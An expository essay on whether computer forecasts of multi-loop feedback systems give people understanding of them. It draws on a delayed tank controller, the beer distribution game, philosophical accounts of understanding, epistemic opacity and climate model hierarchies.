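# Does machine prediction of complex systems give people understanding of them?

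## Why people cannot foresee how systems with many feedback loops behave

A feedback loop is a chain of causes that returns to its starting point and amplifies or counteracts the original change. Births form an amplifying loop because more people have more children, who later have children of their own. A thermostat creates a counteracting loop by turning the heating down as the room warms. A multi-loop system is one whose behaviour comes from several interacting feedback loops, usually with delays between cause and effect and with nonlinear effects, which do not grow in proportion to their causes. Cities, economies, epidemics, supply chains and the climate are examples, and each contains many loops of both kinds.

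People are bad at predicting how a system with many feedback loops will behave. The understanding gap is the difference between how such a system behaves and what a person can work out about it unaided. Computers can now forecast many of these systems well, using two kinds of program. A simulation model computes a system's behaviour from rules or equations that people wrote. A learned predictor is a model, usually a neural network, that engineers fit to data so that it forecasts the system without anyone writing the system's rules. Either can be accurate, but a person who relies on the forecast may understand the system or may only trust a predictor they cannot inspect. Which of these happens depends partly on what people find hard about these systems.

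### A tank with a slow gauge

A small example shows the difficulty with nothing hidden. A controller has to fill a tank to a level of 100. At each step it adds a fixed fraction *a* of the shortfall, but its gauge is slow, so it works from the shortfall of two steps earlier. If the gauge reads more than 100, the controller drains water by the same rule. With *x* for the level and *t* for the step, the whole system is one line:

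x(t+1) = x(t) + a · (100 − x(t−2))

The tank starts empty and the gauge at first reads empty.

| Step | a = 0.3 | a = 0.7 | a = 0.7, level cannot fall below empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 60 | 140 | 140 |
| 3 | 90 | 210 | 210 |
| 4 | 111 | 231 | 231 |
| 5 | 123 | 203 | 203 |
| 6 | 126 | 126 | 126 |
| 7 | 123 | 34 | 34 |
| 8 | 116 | −38 | 0 |
| 9 | 108 | −56 | 0 |
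| 10 | 101 | −10 | 46 |
| 11 | 96 | 86 | 116 |
| 12 | 94 | 196 | 186 |
| 13 | 94 | 273 | 224 |
| 14 | 95 | 282 | 213 |

Anyone can check a single entry by hand, but predicting a whole column is much harder. With *a* = 0.3, the level overshoots to 126, dips to 94 and then settles at 100. With *a* = 0.7, the controller adds 70 three times before the gauge shows any of it, then overcorrects in the other direction. The second peak (282) is higher than the first (231), and the swings keep widening.

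The boundary between settling and widening lies near *a* = 0.62. Let *d* be the level's difference from 100, so that d(t+1) = d(t) − a · d(t−2). The solutions are combinations of powers λᵗ, where λ³ = λ² − a, and they shrink to zero only if every λ has a size below 1. As *a* rises, a pair of complex values of λ reaches size 1 at exactly a = 2 sin 18°, or about 0.618. Below a second threshold, at a = 4/27 or about 0.15, the level approaches 100 from below without ever passing it. A person could reread the rule many times without suspecting that either threshold exists.

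The last column of the table adds a physical fact that the formula leaves out: a tank cannot hold less than nothing. This makes the system nonlinear, because once the tank is empty, further draining has no effect. The swings no longer widen but continue indefinitely in a steady cycle, with peaks between roughly 220 and 231. The added fact is obvious, but its effect on the long-run behaviour is also hard to foresee without running the numbers.

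### Structure and behaviour

Jay Forrester (1971), in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, argued that people in general have this kind of difficulty. Forrester, an engineer at MIT, founded system dynamics, the study of feedback systems by computer simulation, and he based the paper on testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. "The human mind is not adapted to interpreting how social systems behave," he wrote in the version he revised in 1995, and he classed social systems as "multi-loop nonlinear feedback systems". He argued that people never evolved the ability to understand such systems because until very recently nobody needed to. He gave no evidence for this evolutionary explanation, but the rest of his argument doesn't depend on it.

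The tank has only one loop. Systems with several loops are harder to foresee, especially when they are nonlinear. George Richardson's *What Jay Didn't Tell Us* explains why. In a linear system, every rate of change is a fixed weighted sum of the quantities in the system, so the relative strength of the loops never changes. In a nonlinear system, control can pass from one loop to another as the system runs. Richardson's simplest case is a population X that changes at the rate rX − sX². While X is small, the first term dominates, and the population grows faster as it gets larger. As X rises, the squared term catches up, and growth stops when X reaches r/s. The equation is the same throughout, but a different loop now controls the population, and someone who has watched only the early growth has seen little of that loop's effect.

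The most useful part of Forrester's argument is his distinction between a system's structure and its behaviour. Structure is which parts affect which others, and what rule each participant follows; behaviour is what happens over time as a result. Forrester pointed out that everyone already uses models to make decisions, since nobody has an actual city or company in their head. He held that people are usually more accurate about structure than about the behaviour they expect it to produce.

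He based this on his experience with companies in trouble. He and his colleagues asked managers what policies they followed and why, and combined the answers in a computer model. He reported that when modellers refine such a model until it fully agrees with the managers' beliefs, the simulated system usually does not behave as the managers expected. In many companies, the policies the managers described were enough to produce the falling market share or unstable employment that the managers blamed on outside forces.

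This argument holds even if the model misrepresents the real company. Someone who accepts every assumption but expects something the assumptions rule out has made a mistake in working out their consequences. The argument's weakness is that Forrester described a pattern from his own practice and did not report how often it occurred.

Forrester's conclusions about cities are easier to attack because they are only as good as his model. He simulated four popular programmes for depressed inner cities (job creation, training, federal aid and low-cost housing) and found that they ranged from ineffective to harmful. In his model, low-cost housing draws in people who need work while taking up land that employers could have used, and the inflow stops only once living standards have fallen far enough. Richardson recounts that critics objected to the absence of suburbs, and that the MIT group then added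 a suburb and reached much the same conclusions. That answers one objection, but Forrester's own group ran the test.

Forrester concluded from the distinction that people should state a system's structure, because they know a good deal about it, and the computer should derive the behaviour, because it does so reliably. Any error then lies in the assumptions, which others can read and dispute. He stated that such models "are not derived statistically from time-series data".

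Learned predictors end that division, because training takes over finding the structure as well as deriving the behaviour. A neural network trained on a long log of levels from the tank might predict later levels very accurately without anyone involved having to learn that there is a gauge, or that the gauge is two steps late. Whatever structure the training found is spread over numerical weights that no person wrote. Even when people still wrote the rules, philosophers worried about epistemic opacity, the condition in which a person does not know all the steps of a computation that matter to whether its result is justified. With a learned predictor there may be no written rules to go back to, so Forrester's problem needs to be re-examined.

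### The beer distribution game

Forrester's reports from companies are not controlled evidence. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (MIT working paper, 1987; journal version, 1989), John Sterman studied the question in the laboratory with a board game that MIT had long used for teaching.

Four players run a supply chain for beer: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player fills orders from the player below and decides how much to order from the player above. Orders and shipments take weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, each case of unfilled orders costs $1.00, and the team tries to keep its total cost down. Players may not confer, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. The only outside change is that customers buy four cases a week at first and eight a week from week 5 until the end.

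Every team produced large swings. Customers went from ordering four cases a week to eight, but orders grew as they moved up the chain, and the factory's orders peaked at 32 cases a week on average. Stocks ran out, then piled up, in a cycle of about 21 weeks. Teams spent on average ten times as much as Sterman's benchmark. He obtained the benchmark by simulating a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings, using only the information that players had, so lack of information alone does not explain why the players did badly.

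Sterman then fitted the same rule to each player's decisions. In the rule, a player orders what they expect to sell, plus some fraction of the gap between the stock they want and the stock they have, counting some share of the beer already on order as stock they have. A share of 1 means the player counts all the beer on order, and a share of 0 means they ignore it. The rule accounted for about 71% of the variation in orders. The average share was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of the beer on order, so players tended to order more to replace beer that was already on its way.

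The player who ran one of the factories behaved almost exactly like the tank controller. Each week this player ordered 65% of the gap and ignored everything already on order, although it took three weeks to arrive. Orders reached 50 cases a week, and the stock later climbed to 69. In another team, the factory's player counted the whole supply line, corrected 35% of the gap each week, and damped the swings in orders from downstream. The tank also settles if the controller subtracts the water it has added since the last reading. Even with *a* = 0.7, the level then goes 70, 91, 97 and levels off.

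After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a wave that rose to somewhere between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsed, and some refused to believe him when he revealed that actual purchases had been flat. Many thought they would have done better with a better forecast of demand. Sterman replies that even a perfect forecast would not stop someone who ignores the supply line from ordering too much. Croson and Donohue (2006) support him in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*. They told all the players the distribution of customer demand and removed the usual operational causes of swings in orders, but the swings still grew wider up the chain.

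The study has limits as a test of Forrester's claim. Sterman collected 48 games over four years but analysed only 11, discarding those with serious bookkeeping errors, and he notes that this slightly biased the sample toward players who understood the game. The game also combines several difficulties, including time pressure and guessing what three other people will do. The study doesn't show that people are unable to improve. Fu and Gonzalez, who set out to challenge the view that people lack the mental capacity for such tasks, found that performance in the beer game improved significantly with repeated practice. This is good evidence that people can learn one system through repeated play, but a city government or a central bank gets few chances to practise in this way.

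### Errors where there is no feedback at all

People can misjudge how a system behaves even when it has no feedback loops or delays. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave 173 graduate students at MIT a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each of 30 minutes. The system had one stock (the people inside), one inflow and one outflow. Nearly everyone could read the graph, with 96% finding the minute when most people entered and 95% the minute when most left. But only 44% could say when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest.

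The students did not need to calculate the answer. The number of people in the store rises as long as more enter than leave, so it peaks at minute 13, where the two lines cross. The most common wrong answer, given by 29% of the students, was minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. Cronin and colleagues call this mistake the correlation heuristic, in which people assume that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows. People make the same mistake about greenhouse gases. Emissions were then about double the rate at which natural processes remove the gases from the air, so concentrations would keep rising, even as emissions fell, until emissions came down to the rate of removal. Yet earlier experiments had found that most adults expect concentrations to fall along with emissions.

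The obvious explanations for these errors found little support. Using 12 minutes of data and smaller numbers made no significant difference, and neither did presenting the data in tables or plain text. Bar charts helped a little at most. Problems about bathtubs and cars were no easier than problems about shops. In one experiment, students could leave early once all their answers were right, and otherwise had to stay for up to an hour. On the first attempt, 16% found the fullest minute and 13% the emptiest. By the sixth attempt, after the researchers had marked each wrong answer, 81% and 84% had found them, and the rest never did.

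These results support Forrester's conclusion but cast some doubt on his explanation, which blamed loops and nonlinearity. Part of the difficulty appears to begin with adding inflows and subtracting outflows, a simpler task that every multi-loop system involves many times. The students knew the necessary mathematics (all had taken calculus), but many applied the wrong idea without noticing, so limited capacity for mental calculation cannot fully explain the difficulty either.

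### Complex algorithms that people can predict

People can predict some complex systems too. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,250 Americans online for *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* and assigned each of them one of 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media. Participants saw a ranked feed but weren't told how the algorithm worked. They practised with feedback, then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

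Popowski and colleagues expected people to succeed if and only if an algorithm met three criteria. It had to be available, meaning the concept behind it comes easily to mind; compact, meaning it amounts to a single idea; and aligned, meaning the person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way. Accuracy averaged 85% for algorithms that met all three criteria and 54% for the others. The two groups did not overlap, since accuracy was 79.6% on the hardest algorithm in the first group and 61.6% on the easiest in the second.

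How well people did depended on how hard the algorithm's idea was for them to grasp, and hardly at all on how much computation it performed. They did well with a ranking by writing quality, for which a large language model scored each post. They did badly with a ranking by the proportion of commas, which is much easier to compute, but which hardly anyone thinks of.

The theory warrants some caution because Popowski and colleagues themselves sorted the algorithms, using yes-or-no judgements, and "aligned" comes close to meaning "predictable by someone who has the right idea". Two participants also scored almost perfectly on an algorithm that counted first-person pronouns while believing that it ranked posts by age, because pronoun count and age happened to go together in that set of posts. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that the person making it knows what they are predicting.

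It is unclear how far this result carries over to systems with many feedback loops. Popowski and colleagues tested fixed algorithms in one domain, and each algorithm took in posts and returned them in order, with no delay, accumulation or feedback loop. The hard part was finding the rule. Participants who had described it completely went on to predict with 97.5% accuracy, so prediction was easy once they knew the rule. With the tank, prediction is the hard part. The rule is in plain view and about as short as a rule can be, but a person who knows it perfectly can still have no idea whether the level will settle.

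Forrester's claim therefore needs narrowing. People can anticipate very complicated machinery when its output at each moment expresses an idea they already have, but they go wrong when they must follow even a simple rule through many rounds in which each result feeds the next. An accurate learned predictor of an economy or an epidemic is hard to anticipate, even when its subject is familiar, because people would have to forecast the system themselves to know what the predictor will forecast, and they can't.

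## What understanding a system requires beyond forecasting it

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment and the products of every chemical reaction. They expect that it would revolutionise science but leave scientists dissatisfied, because scientists would also want to grasp how the predictions come about. Others might object that someone with every right answer has nothing left to want. Resolving this disagreement requires an account of what understanding is and what it adds to being right.

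### Accounts of understanding

The philosopher Henk de Regt ties understanding to theories that people can use. De Regt and Dieks (2003) argued in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* that whether a theory is intelligible depends on the context and can change over time. According to De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026) in *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself. Intelligibility is the value scientists place on the qualities of a theory that make it easier for them to use, so it depends on their skills as well as on the theory. A theory is intelligible if scientists can see its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation, but this test is not a necessary condition, since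 other disciplines may need other tests.

Someone who can read the tank controller's rule but has no idea whether the level will settle fails this test. Someone passes, without computing any entries, if they can see that a controller acting on old readings will keep adding water after the tank is full, and that stronger corrections make this worse. They can't tell that the boundary lies near *a* = 0.62, but de Regt doesn't require that. On his account, understanding a system closes part of the understanding gap, because the person can work out roughly how the system behaves from its structure, unaided.

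De Regt thinks a theory can provide understanding without being true. In *Scientific understanding truth or dare*, he identifies understanding with the skill of using a theory to generate predictions, rather than with a kind of knowledge. A reviewer of his 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, objected that a just-so story, an explanation made up to fit the facts, could meet all his conditions for understanding. The natural way to address this is to test the explanation on cases its author did not have in mind.

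The philosopher Alison Hills treats understanding why something is so as a set of abilities to explain it and to draw the right conclusions in new cases. A person who hears that the level swings because the gauge is slow knows why it swings. But they lack the abilities Hills describes if they can't say what a faster gauge would do, or recognise the same fault in a shower that takes ten seconds to respond to the tap.

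James Woodward, a philosopher of causation, is more specific about the new cases. On his view, an explanation shows how an outcome depends on other things, so whoever has the explanation can answer what-if questions about how the system would behave if some part of it or some action were different. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) uses such questions as a practical test of understanding, both for machines that people design and for natural phenomena. Some what-if questions are harder than others. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) contrasts asking how the probability of heart failure changes if a patient takes up exercise with asking whether a given patient would have suffered heart failure had they started exercising a year earlier. Answering the second question requires holding fixed everything else that happened to that patient.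 The tank involves no chance, so the same calculation answers both kinds of question.

In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) propose that understanding is the state of mind that makes these abilities possible. On their account, understanding a domain means having a mental model of it, an internal representation whose parts relate to one another as the parts of the domain do, and which makes the domain easier to predict and to describe briefly. They measure how well a model predicts by surprise, which is −log *p* for an outcome to which the model gave probability *p*. Surprise is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Under a good model, the outcomes that actually happen have low surprise on average.

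Queloz and Beckmann also argue that people care about understanding because it is a sign of robust competence, the ability to succeed in unfamiliar situations as well as routine ones. They call this the Proxy Hypothesis. People look for robust competence when deciding whom to trust and learn from, but it is hard to observe directly. Nobody can watch a mechanic repair every possible engine, but anyone can ask why this engine overheats and what a stuck thermostat would do. A mechanic who answers well probably has a model that will work on other engines too.

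### The argument that prediction is enough

Someone who finds all this unnecessary can argue as follows.

1. Understanding is worth having for the competence it brings.
2. Competence shows in prediction.
3. So a good enough predictor leaves out nothing worth having.

Several philosophers treat understanding largely as a matter of competence. Queloz and Beckmann cite Robert Brandom, who equates understanding with practical mastery. On his view, a student of mathematics should practise the moves until they succeed, not wait for a flash of insight. Queloz and Beckmann also cite Philipp Koralus, who holds that competence is the part of understanding worth caring about. Medical practice seems to support this view. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still use lithium without one.

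The argument can draw on statistics and machine learning for its second premise. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) traces the idea to Leo Breiman and Vladimir Vapnik, who saw the goal of such modelling as finding a function that predicts well, whatever it reveals about the world. It argues that opacity weakens scientists' control over only a narrow set of scientific goals, provided they can check predictions against their community's standards.

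The compression argument goes further and holds that a good predictor already has understanding. It begins with a result in information theory. If a model gives high probability to what happens next, a short code can record what happens, because the likely outcomes can have the short codes. Anyone who can predict a sequence can therefore compress it, and the reverse also holds. The best description of some data *D* uses the model *M* that makes this total as small as possible:

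L(M) + L(D|M)

L(M) is the length of the model, and L(D|M) is the length of whatever the model fails to predict. For a log of the tank's levels, M could be the controller's rule and the remainder just the starting level. Finding M looks much like working out how the tank operates, and the mathematician Gregory Chaitin concluded that "comprehension is compression". Ilya Sutskever, a leading developer of neural networks, applied the idea to language models. He argued that to predict the last page of a detective story, a model has to work out the facts, lies and motives that lead to the culprit.

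In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld gives a philosophical version of this account, in which one person understands something better than another to the extent that the first can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. He describes a fellow student who memorised a long logic proof for an exam. If the student had forgotten one step, he would have been lost, whereas a logician remembers a few main ideas and rebuilds the rest.

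### Testing the premises

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, assume that AI is more accurate than human researchers at the core tasks of science and argue that human understanding would still matter for three reasons. Understanding is valuable in itself. A community needs it to foresee failures, find their causes and fix them, including failures of the AI itself. People also need to understand something before they can contest or direct it.

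The claim that understanding is valuable in itself will not persuade anyone who doesn't already believe it. The other two reasons are more persuasive because noticing that a predictor has gone wrong and knowing what to do next are also forms of competence, which a defender of competence wants too. Heidari and Mohseni accept that the possibility of failure would be a weaker reason to seek understanding if people could verify that the systems were reliable, and they would let doctors use a treatment that works while researchers look for the explanation. The first premise therefore still holds in a modified form. Understanding may be worth having mostly for competence, so long as competence includes judging and correcting the predictor.

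The more serious problem with the second premise is that predictions show competence only if they cover situations that differ from those already seen. A student who has learned the principle and one who has memorised the answers can both get a perfect score on an exam. Queloz and Beckmann point out that the difference appears only when the questions change.

Compressing records always captures some structure, but that structure may belong to the records rather than to the system they describe, so compression alone does not show an understanding of the system. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of planetary observations by the astronomer Tycho Brahe to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's catalogue by rewriting it in shorthand, but this would have used regularities in the notation, while Kepler used regularities in the planets' motion. Only Kepler's laws can be used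 to predict where Venus will be next month.

This defeats the claim that all compression is understanding, but not the claim that good prediction is, because the stenographer can't predict the planets at all. The tank is a better counterexample, because a model can predict it very well and still miss how it works. With *a* = 0.3, the level settles at 100 and stays there. Anyone who starts logging after that can compress a million readings into the instruction "repeat 100". This instruction is almost as short as a model can be, and it predicts perfectly until someone disturbs the tank, but it contains nothing about the gauge, the delay or the controller. Sutskever claimed that good compression must extract all the secrets hidden in the data, but even if that is true, these readings contain no information about the delay.

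Learned predictors sometimes have the same weakness. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) describes an experiment in which Vafa and colleagues trained models on planetary orbits. The models predicted the planets' paths accurately, but when the researchers probed them, they found that the models had consistently failed to learn Newtonian mechanics. The paper also reports that large models of gene activity do not yet beat simpler methods at predicting the effects of perturbing the system.

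Posner and colleagues argue for a different model design, but they acknowledge that networks trained on protein sequences have developed internal features that match known biological structures, such as binding sites. Training a model to predict can lead it to represent a system's structure, but accurate forecasts do not guarantee that it does.

A defender of the argument can reply that these predictors were not good enough, and that a good enough one would also be right about the disturbed tank and the altered cell. This reply keeps the second premise true by changing the meaning of "predictor": forecasting a system as it stands would no longer be enough, and the machine would also have to answer every what-if question. Even then, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises don't specify who has the competence.

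### Whether the machine, its user or both together understand

People can easily mistake a machine's ability to predict the economy for their own understanding of it. Whether the machine understands the economy, whether its user does, and whether the two together do are separate questions that may have different answers.

Queloz and Beckmann's definition of understanding requires only a mental model with the right structure, so a machine could understand the tank. A network would be a candidate if it had some internal counterpart of the two-step delay, but not if it had learned "repeat 100". Wilkenfeld treats understanding as a state of persons, which he thinks computer scientists are usually trying to mimic.

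A very accurate network may have what Queloz and Beckmann call opaque understanding, which combines high predictive power with a model too complicated for anyone to communicate. They explain it by adding a weight, λ, to the formula for compression, so that a learner tries to minimise L(D|M) + λL(M). With a large λ, the learner will sacrifice some accuracy for a simpler model. People want simple models because they have limited memory, must show others that they know what they are talking about, and must teach what they know in a reasonable time. Newton's laws meet all these needs and still predict extremely well. A network trained only for accuracy doesn't have to convince or teach anyone, so Queloz and Beckmann expect it to end up with a model that predicts well but is too complicated to communicate. They place many deep learning systems and large climate models in this category.

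Their argument explains why opacity is likely, but they do not measure it. The argument also doesn't settle whether a simpler model could be equally accurate. Such a model exists for the tank, but may not for a city. People would then have to choose between an accurate model they can't follow and a rough one they can.

Even if a machine understands a system, its user gains no understanding from it when the machine's understanding is opaque. Heidari and Mohseni write that people can acquire knowledge through testimony but must grasp something themselves to understand it. *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (2024) fits this into de Regt's account by treating AI oracles as theories with low intelligibility, so the user has something like a theory but can't see its consequences without running it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) adds that explanations and answers to what-if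 questions are hard to extract from an opaque model.

It is harder to say whether a user and a machine together understand a system, because groups can understand things that no member grasps entirely. For example, no single engineer knows every part of an airliner. Heidari and Mohseni accept this but require the people in the group to hold the understanding collectively, since otherwise a group could count as understanding something that none of its members grasped at all. They consider the objection that science has always depended on trusting other people. They answer that people can question human experts and hold them to account, but if no human understands a machine's output, nobody can answer questions about it.

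If the task is to keep the tank level, the pair's combined competence counts, and it matters little whether the person or the machine has it. But a person deciding whether to go on trusting the machine can't rely on the machine's competence to make that decision, and needs their own understanding.

### An oracle for the tank

Suppose a person knows nothing about the tank's controller but has an oracle that gives the level at any future step. If *a* = 0.7 and the level can't fall below empty, the oracle correctly forecasts that the level will swing forever without rising above 231.

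The person can forecast the tank's swings perfectly but can't explain them. A slow gauge would produce the same numbers, and so would an outsider who opens and closes a valve on a schedule. Players of the beer distribution game wrongly blamed an outside cause, their customers, for swings in their own orders.

Suppose an engineer offers to cut the gauge's delay from two steps to one. The oracle forecasts only the tank as it is, so it can't help the person decide whether to accept. With the shorter delay, the level goes 70, 140, 161, 133, 90, 67, and the swings then die out around 100. Someone who understood the tank could have predicted a smaller overshoot, because the controller would add 70 twice, instead of three times, before the gauge showed any of it. Predicting that the swings die out takes some algebra. The difference from 100 now follows d(t+1) = d(t) − a · d(t−1), and for *a* = 0.7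 the size of its swings is multiplied by √0.7, or about 0.84, at each step.

The person also can't tell when the predictions would fail. An oracle that is always right never fails, but any real predictor is reliable only under some conditions. Suppose the tank's rim is at 240. The level has never passed 231, so a predictor fitted to past levels doesn't account for the rim. Someone then restarts the tank from empty with a target of 110. The predictor gives a first peak of 254, but the tank overflows at 240. The tank has entered a new regime, a range of conditions within which a system keeps the same pattern of behaviour. The person couldn't have foreseen the error from the predictor's track record, which is its measured accuracy on past cases.

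If the oracle also answers what-if questions, the person can vary the delay and the strength of the correction and find the point at which the swings stop dying out. The oracle's answers would produce this table, ignoring the limit at empty.

| Delay of the gauge | Swings die out if *a* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| One step | 1 |
| Two steps | 0.62 |
| Three steps | 0.45 |

The pattern is that a slower gauge requires a gentler correction. Someone who notices this and works out why has gained understanding from the oracle. Krenn and colleagues describe computers in this role as microscopes, which reveal what people could not otherwise observe, while people do the generalising.

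But the person doesn't have to do this work. They could ask one question whenever they had a decision to make, follow the answer and forget it, and after a thousand correct answers they might still have no idea why the tank's water level swings. They also have to know what to ask. They won't ask about the gauge's delay if they've never heard of the gauge, or what happens when water reaches the rim if they've never seen the rim. Asking the oracle about its limits would help only if those answers were reliable too, and the person would be using the oracle to check itself.

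People who have only the answers for the tank also can't apply them to other systems, so they would need new predictions for the beer game. The factory player in that game who ignored the beer on order made the same mistake as the controller. Someone who had drawn the general rule from the table would expect that mistake to cause trouble there too.

If a predictor covered every system and included explanations and limits with its predictions, a person using it would have access to almost all the information that understanding requires. But a person who had learned nothing from the predictor would still not understand the systems it covers. This matters only if the person will ever have to judge the predictor, overrule it or manage without it.

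### Five tests of understanding

The accounts' definitions of understanding differ, but their descriptions of how someone who has it would perform are largely the same. These shared descriptions provide five tests, each of which applies separately to a machine, its user and the two together.

| Test | What passing requires | Example from the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Saying what the system will do under present conditions | Giving the level ten steps from now |
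| Explaining | Saying which parts and connections produce the behaviour | Tracing the swings to corrections that follow old readings |
| Answering what-if questions | Saying what a change to the system or to someone's actions would do | Saying what happens if the delay falls to one step |
| Knowing where the forecast fails | Naming conditions under which it should no longer be trusted | Pointing out that the predictor has no data on overflow |
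| Carrying the knowledge to a changed system | Using the same ideas where the parts or setting differ | Expecting swings from a factory that ignores the beer it has on order |

A person can fail the forecasting test and still understand a system. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of historians, who can seldom predict events but may still grasp how political and economic pressures led to a war. Passing the explaining test is little proof of understanding by itself, since a person can memorise an explanation. What-if questions and tests on changed systems are harder to prepare for, provided the examiner chooses them afterwards. The person must also answer without the machine's help, because otherwise the test measures only what the two can do together.

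## Whether running a simulation that people wrote gives them understanding

A simulation model should be the easiest case for someone who wants to both understand and forecast a system, because people wrote the rules and can read them. The machine only works out what follows from those rules. If users still can't explain a forecast, the reason isn't that the model's assumptions were hidden from them.

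### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term epistemic opacity for the remaining difficulty. Humphreys (2008), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines a process as opaque to a person X at time t if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". In a simulation, these elements are mainly the computations that lead from the equations to the output. A climate model that covers 400 years in half-hour steps takes about seven million steps, each with many calculations.

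Because the definition concerns one person at one time, some opacity is easy to remove. For example, someone who hasn't checked the table of tank levels could check it. Humphreys calls a process *essentially* opaque to X if X, by nature, cannot know all the relevant elements. He puts most processes in computational science in this class, since no person or group could in practice follow so many computations.

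Even with better tools, people can't follow every step of a simulation, but better mathematics can make that unnecessary. Humphreys accepts that an exact solution to a model's equations would eliminate the opacity. For the tank, algebra already shows that the swings die out at *a* = 0.6, because the boundary is at 0.618, so nobody has to follow a thousand steps to find out. This would have been hard to tell by watching, since each swing is only about 8% smaller than the last.

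Climate modellers have no such solution, and may never get one. The word "essential" is slightly awkward here, because the opacity depends on the available mathematics as well as on human nature. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, which fits the tank better than a sharp division. A 2026 post on the blog Crooked Timber treats opacity largely as a drawback to be weighed against the value of the output.

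People can write a simulation's rules and still not understand its results. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* quotes the philosopher Eric Winsberg's observation that climate modellers do not always know which features of their models account for the models' successes and failures. The paper finds the same problem in simulations of hot plasma around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, even though physicists wrote the equations. It also argues that some of the problems with using machine learning to study black holes come from these simulations rather than from the opacity of the learned models.

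### Knowing every step

In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) imagines a scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every relevant computation in a simulation. She may know that a variable exceeded 0.8 at one step and 1 at the next without grasping that the first fact helped to cause the second. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one computation had gone differently. Beisbart concludes that Humphreys's definition is too narrow and proposes that a method is opaque to the extent that it is hard to know and understand why its results arise.

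His main example is a run of HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office, which gave a global sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A modeller can explain this figure by saying that the model started from certain conditions and contains certain equations, and that tests show the program solves them accurately enough. All of this is true, but the modeller could have said the same if the figure had been 0.32 metres.

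Beisbart therefore tests for understanding using the abilities Alison Hills describes, which include drawing the right conclusions about similar cases. A modeller who understands the result should be able to say how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what change would bring it down to 0.32 metres. The equations are too hard to solve on paper, so the modeller usually has to run the model again to answer. By this standard, people can know why a simulation gave its result and still not understand that result.

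### Held's hierarchy of models

The climate scientist Isaac Held (2005) had described the same trouble in his own field in *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling*. He wrote that climate scientists simulate the climate by capturing as much of its dynamics as they can, but understand it by simplifying. The comprehensive models kept improving, but researchers had not managed to connect them to the simpler ones. In a draft from January 2004, Held called this "the widening gap between simulation and understanding". He based this judgement on his knowledge of the field and did not try to measure the gap.

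Held asks why anyone should care about understanding a climate model if its simulations are good. If modellers could build the model from components they had tested separately, perhaps nobody would need to understand the whole. Radiation in clear skies comes close to this ideal, because modellers check their fast calculations against much more detailed ones. But when Held wrote, they had reached little agreement on the right formula for the deep convection of moist air, which drives tropical storms.

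Without this kind of testing, model-building becomes what Held calls engineering, "or even tinkering". Modellers try changes that seem promising, and many improvements come by luck. For example, models tended to exaggerate a double band of rain in the tropical east Pacific. A team that knew which aspect of its convection formula was responsible could fix this with less trial and error. Comparing the world's big models shows which results they share, but they differ in too many ways at once for the comparison to show why they disagree about the rest.

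Held's remedy is a hierarchy of models, from very simple to comprehensive, in which researchers add or remove the main sources of complexity and study what changes. Other researchers had already called for such hierarchies, and Held defends them with an analogy from biology. Biologists can study bacteria, fruit flies and mice as well as people, and Held thinks they would have progressed much more slowly if each had studied a favourite insect instead of so many working on the same few organisms. Climate scientists have to build their own simple systems and then persuade one another to use them. Held chose a two-layer model of the atmosphere from 1956, which contains no water vapour, as the *E. coli* of climate models.

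The analogy with biology is weakest on whether lessons from a simple system apply to a more complex one. Much of what holds for a fruit fly's cells also holds for a person's, because the two share ancestors. A simulated dry atmosphere with two layers has no such relationship to the real one, so researchers have to show that each lesson carries over. Held wants models of intermediate complexity for this reason.

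### How a hierarchy explains a result

The tank illustrates the method. With *a* = 0.7 and a level that can't fall below empty, the simulation produces swings that never end. To explain them, someone could go down the hierarchy and back up.

1. Remove the limit at empty. The swings now grow forever, so the limit is what stops their growth, but it doesn't cause them.
2. Remove the delay as well. The level goes 70, 91, 97 and approaches 100 without passing it, so the swings depend on the delay.
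3. Solve what is left by hand. Each step leaves 30% of the shortfall, then 30% of that, and so on down to nothing.
4. Put the delay and the limit back, and predict something new before running the full model. If stale readings cause the swings, a gentler correction should let the tank settle. With *a* = 0.5, the level peaks at 175, dips to 44 and then settles.

The last step matters most. Without it, the simpler models might explain only themselves.

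The order in which parts are removed also matters. Someone who removed the delay first might conclude that the limit at empty was irrelevant, because without the delay the level never drops. But the limit determines how the full system behaves in the long run. In a system with several loops, the effect of one part often depends on which others are present, so studying a single simplified model can mislead people. This supports Held's view that understanding comes from the relations among all the models in a hierarchy.

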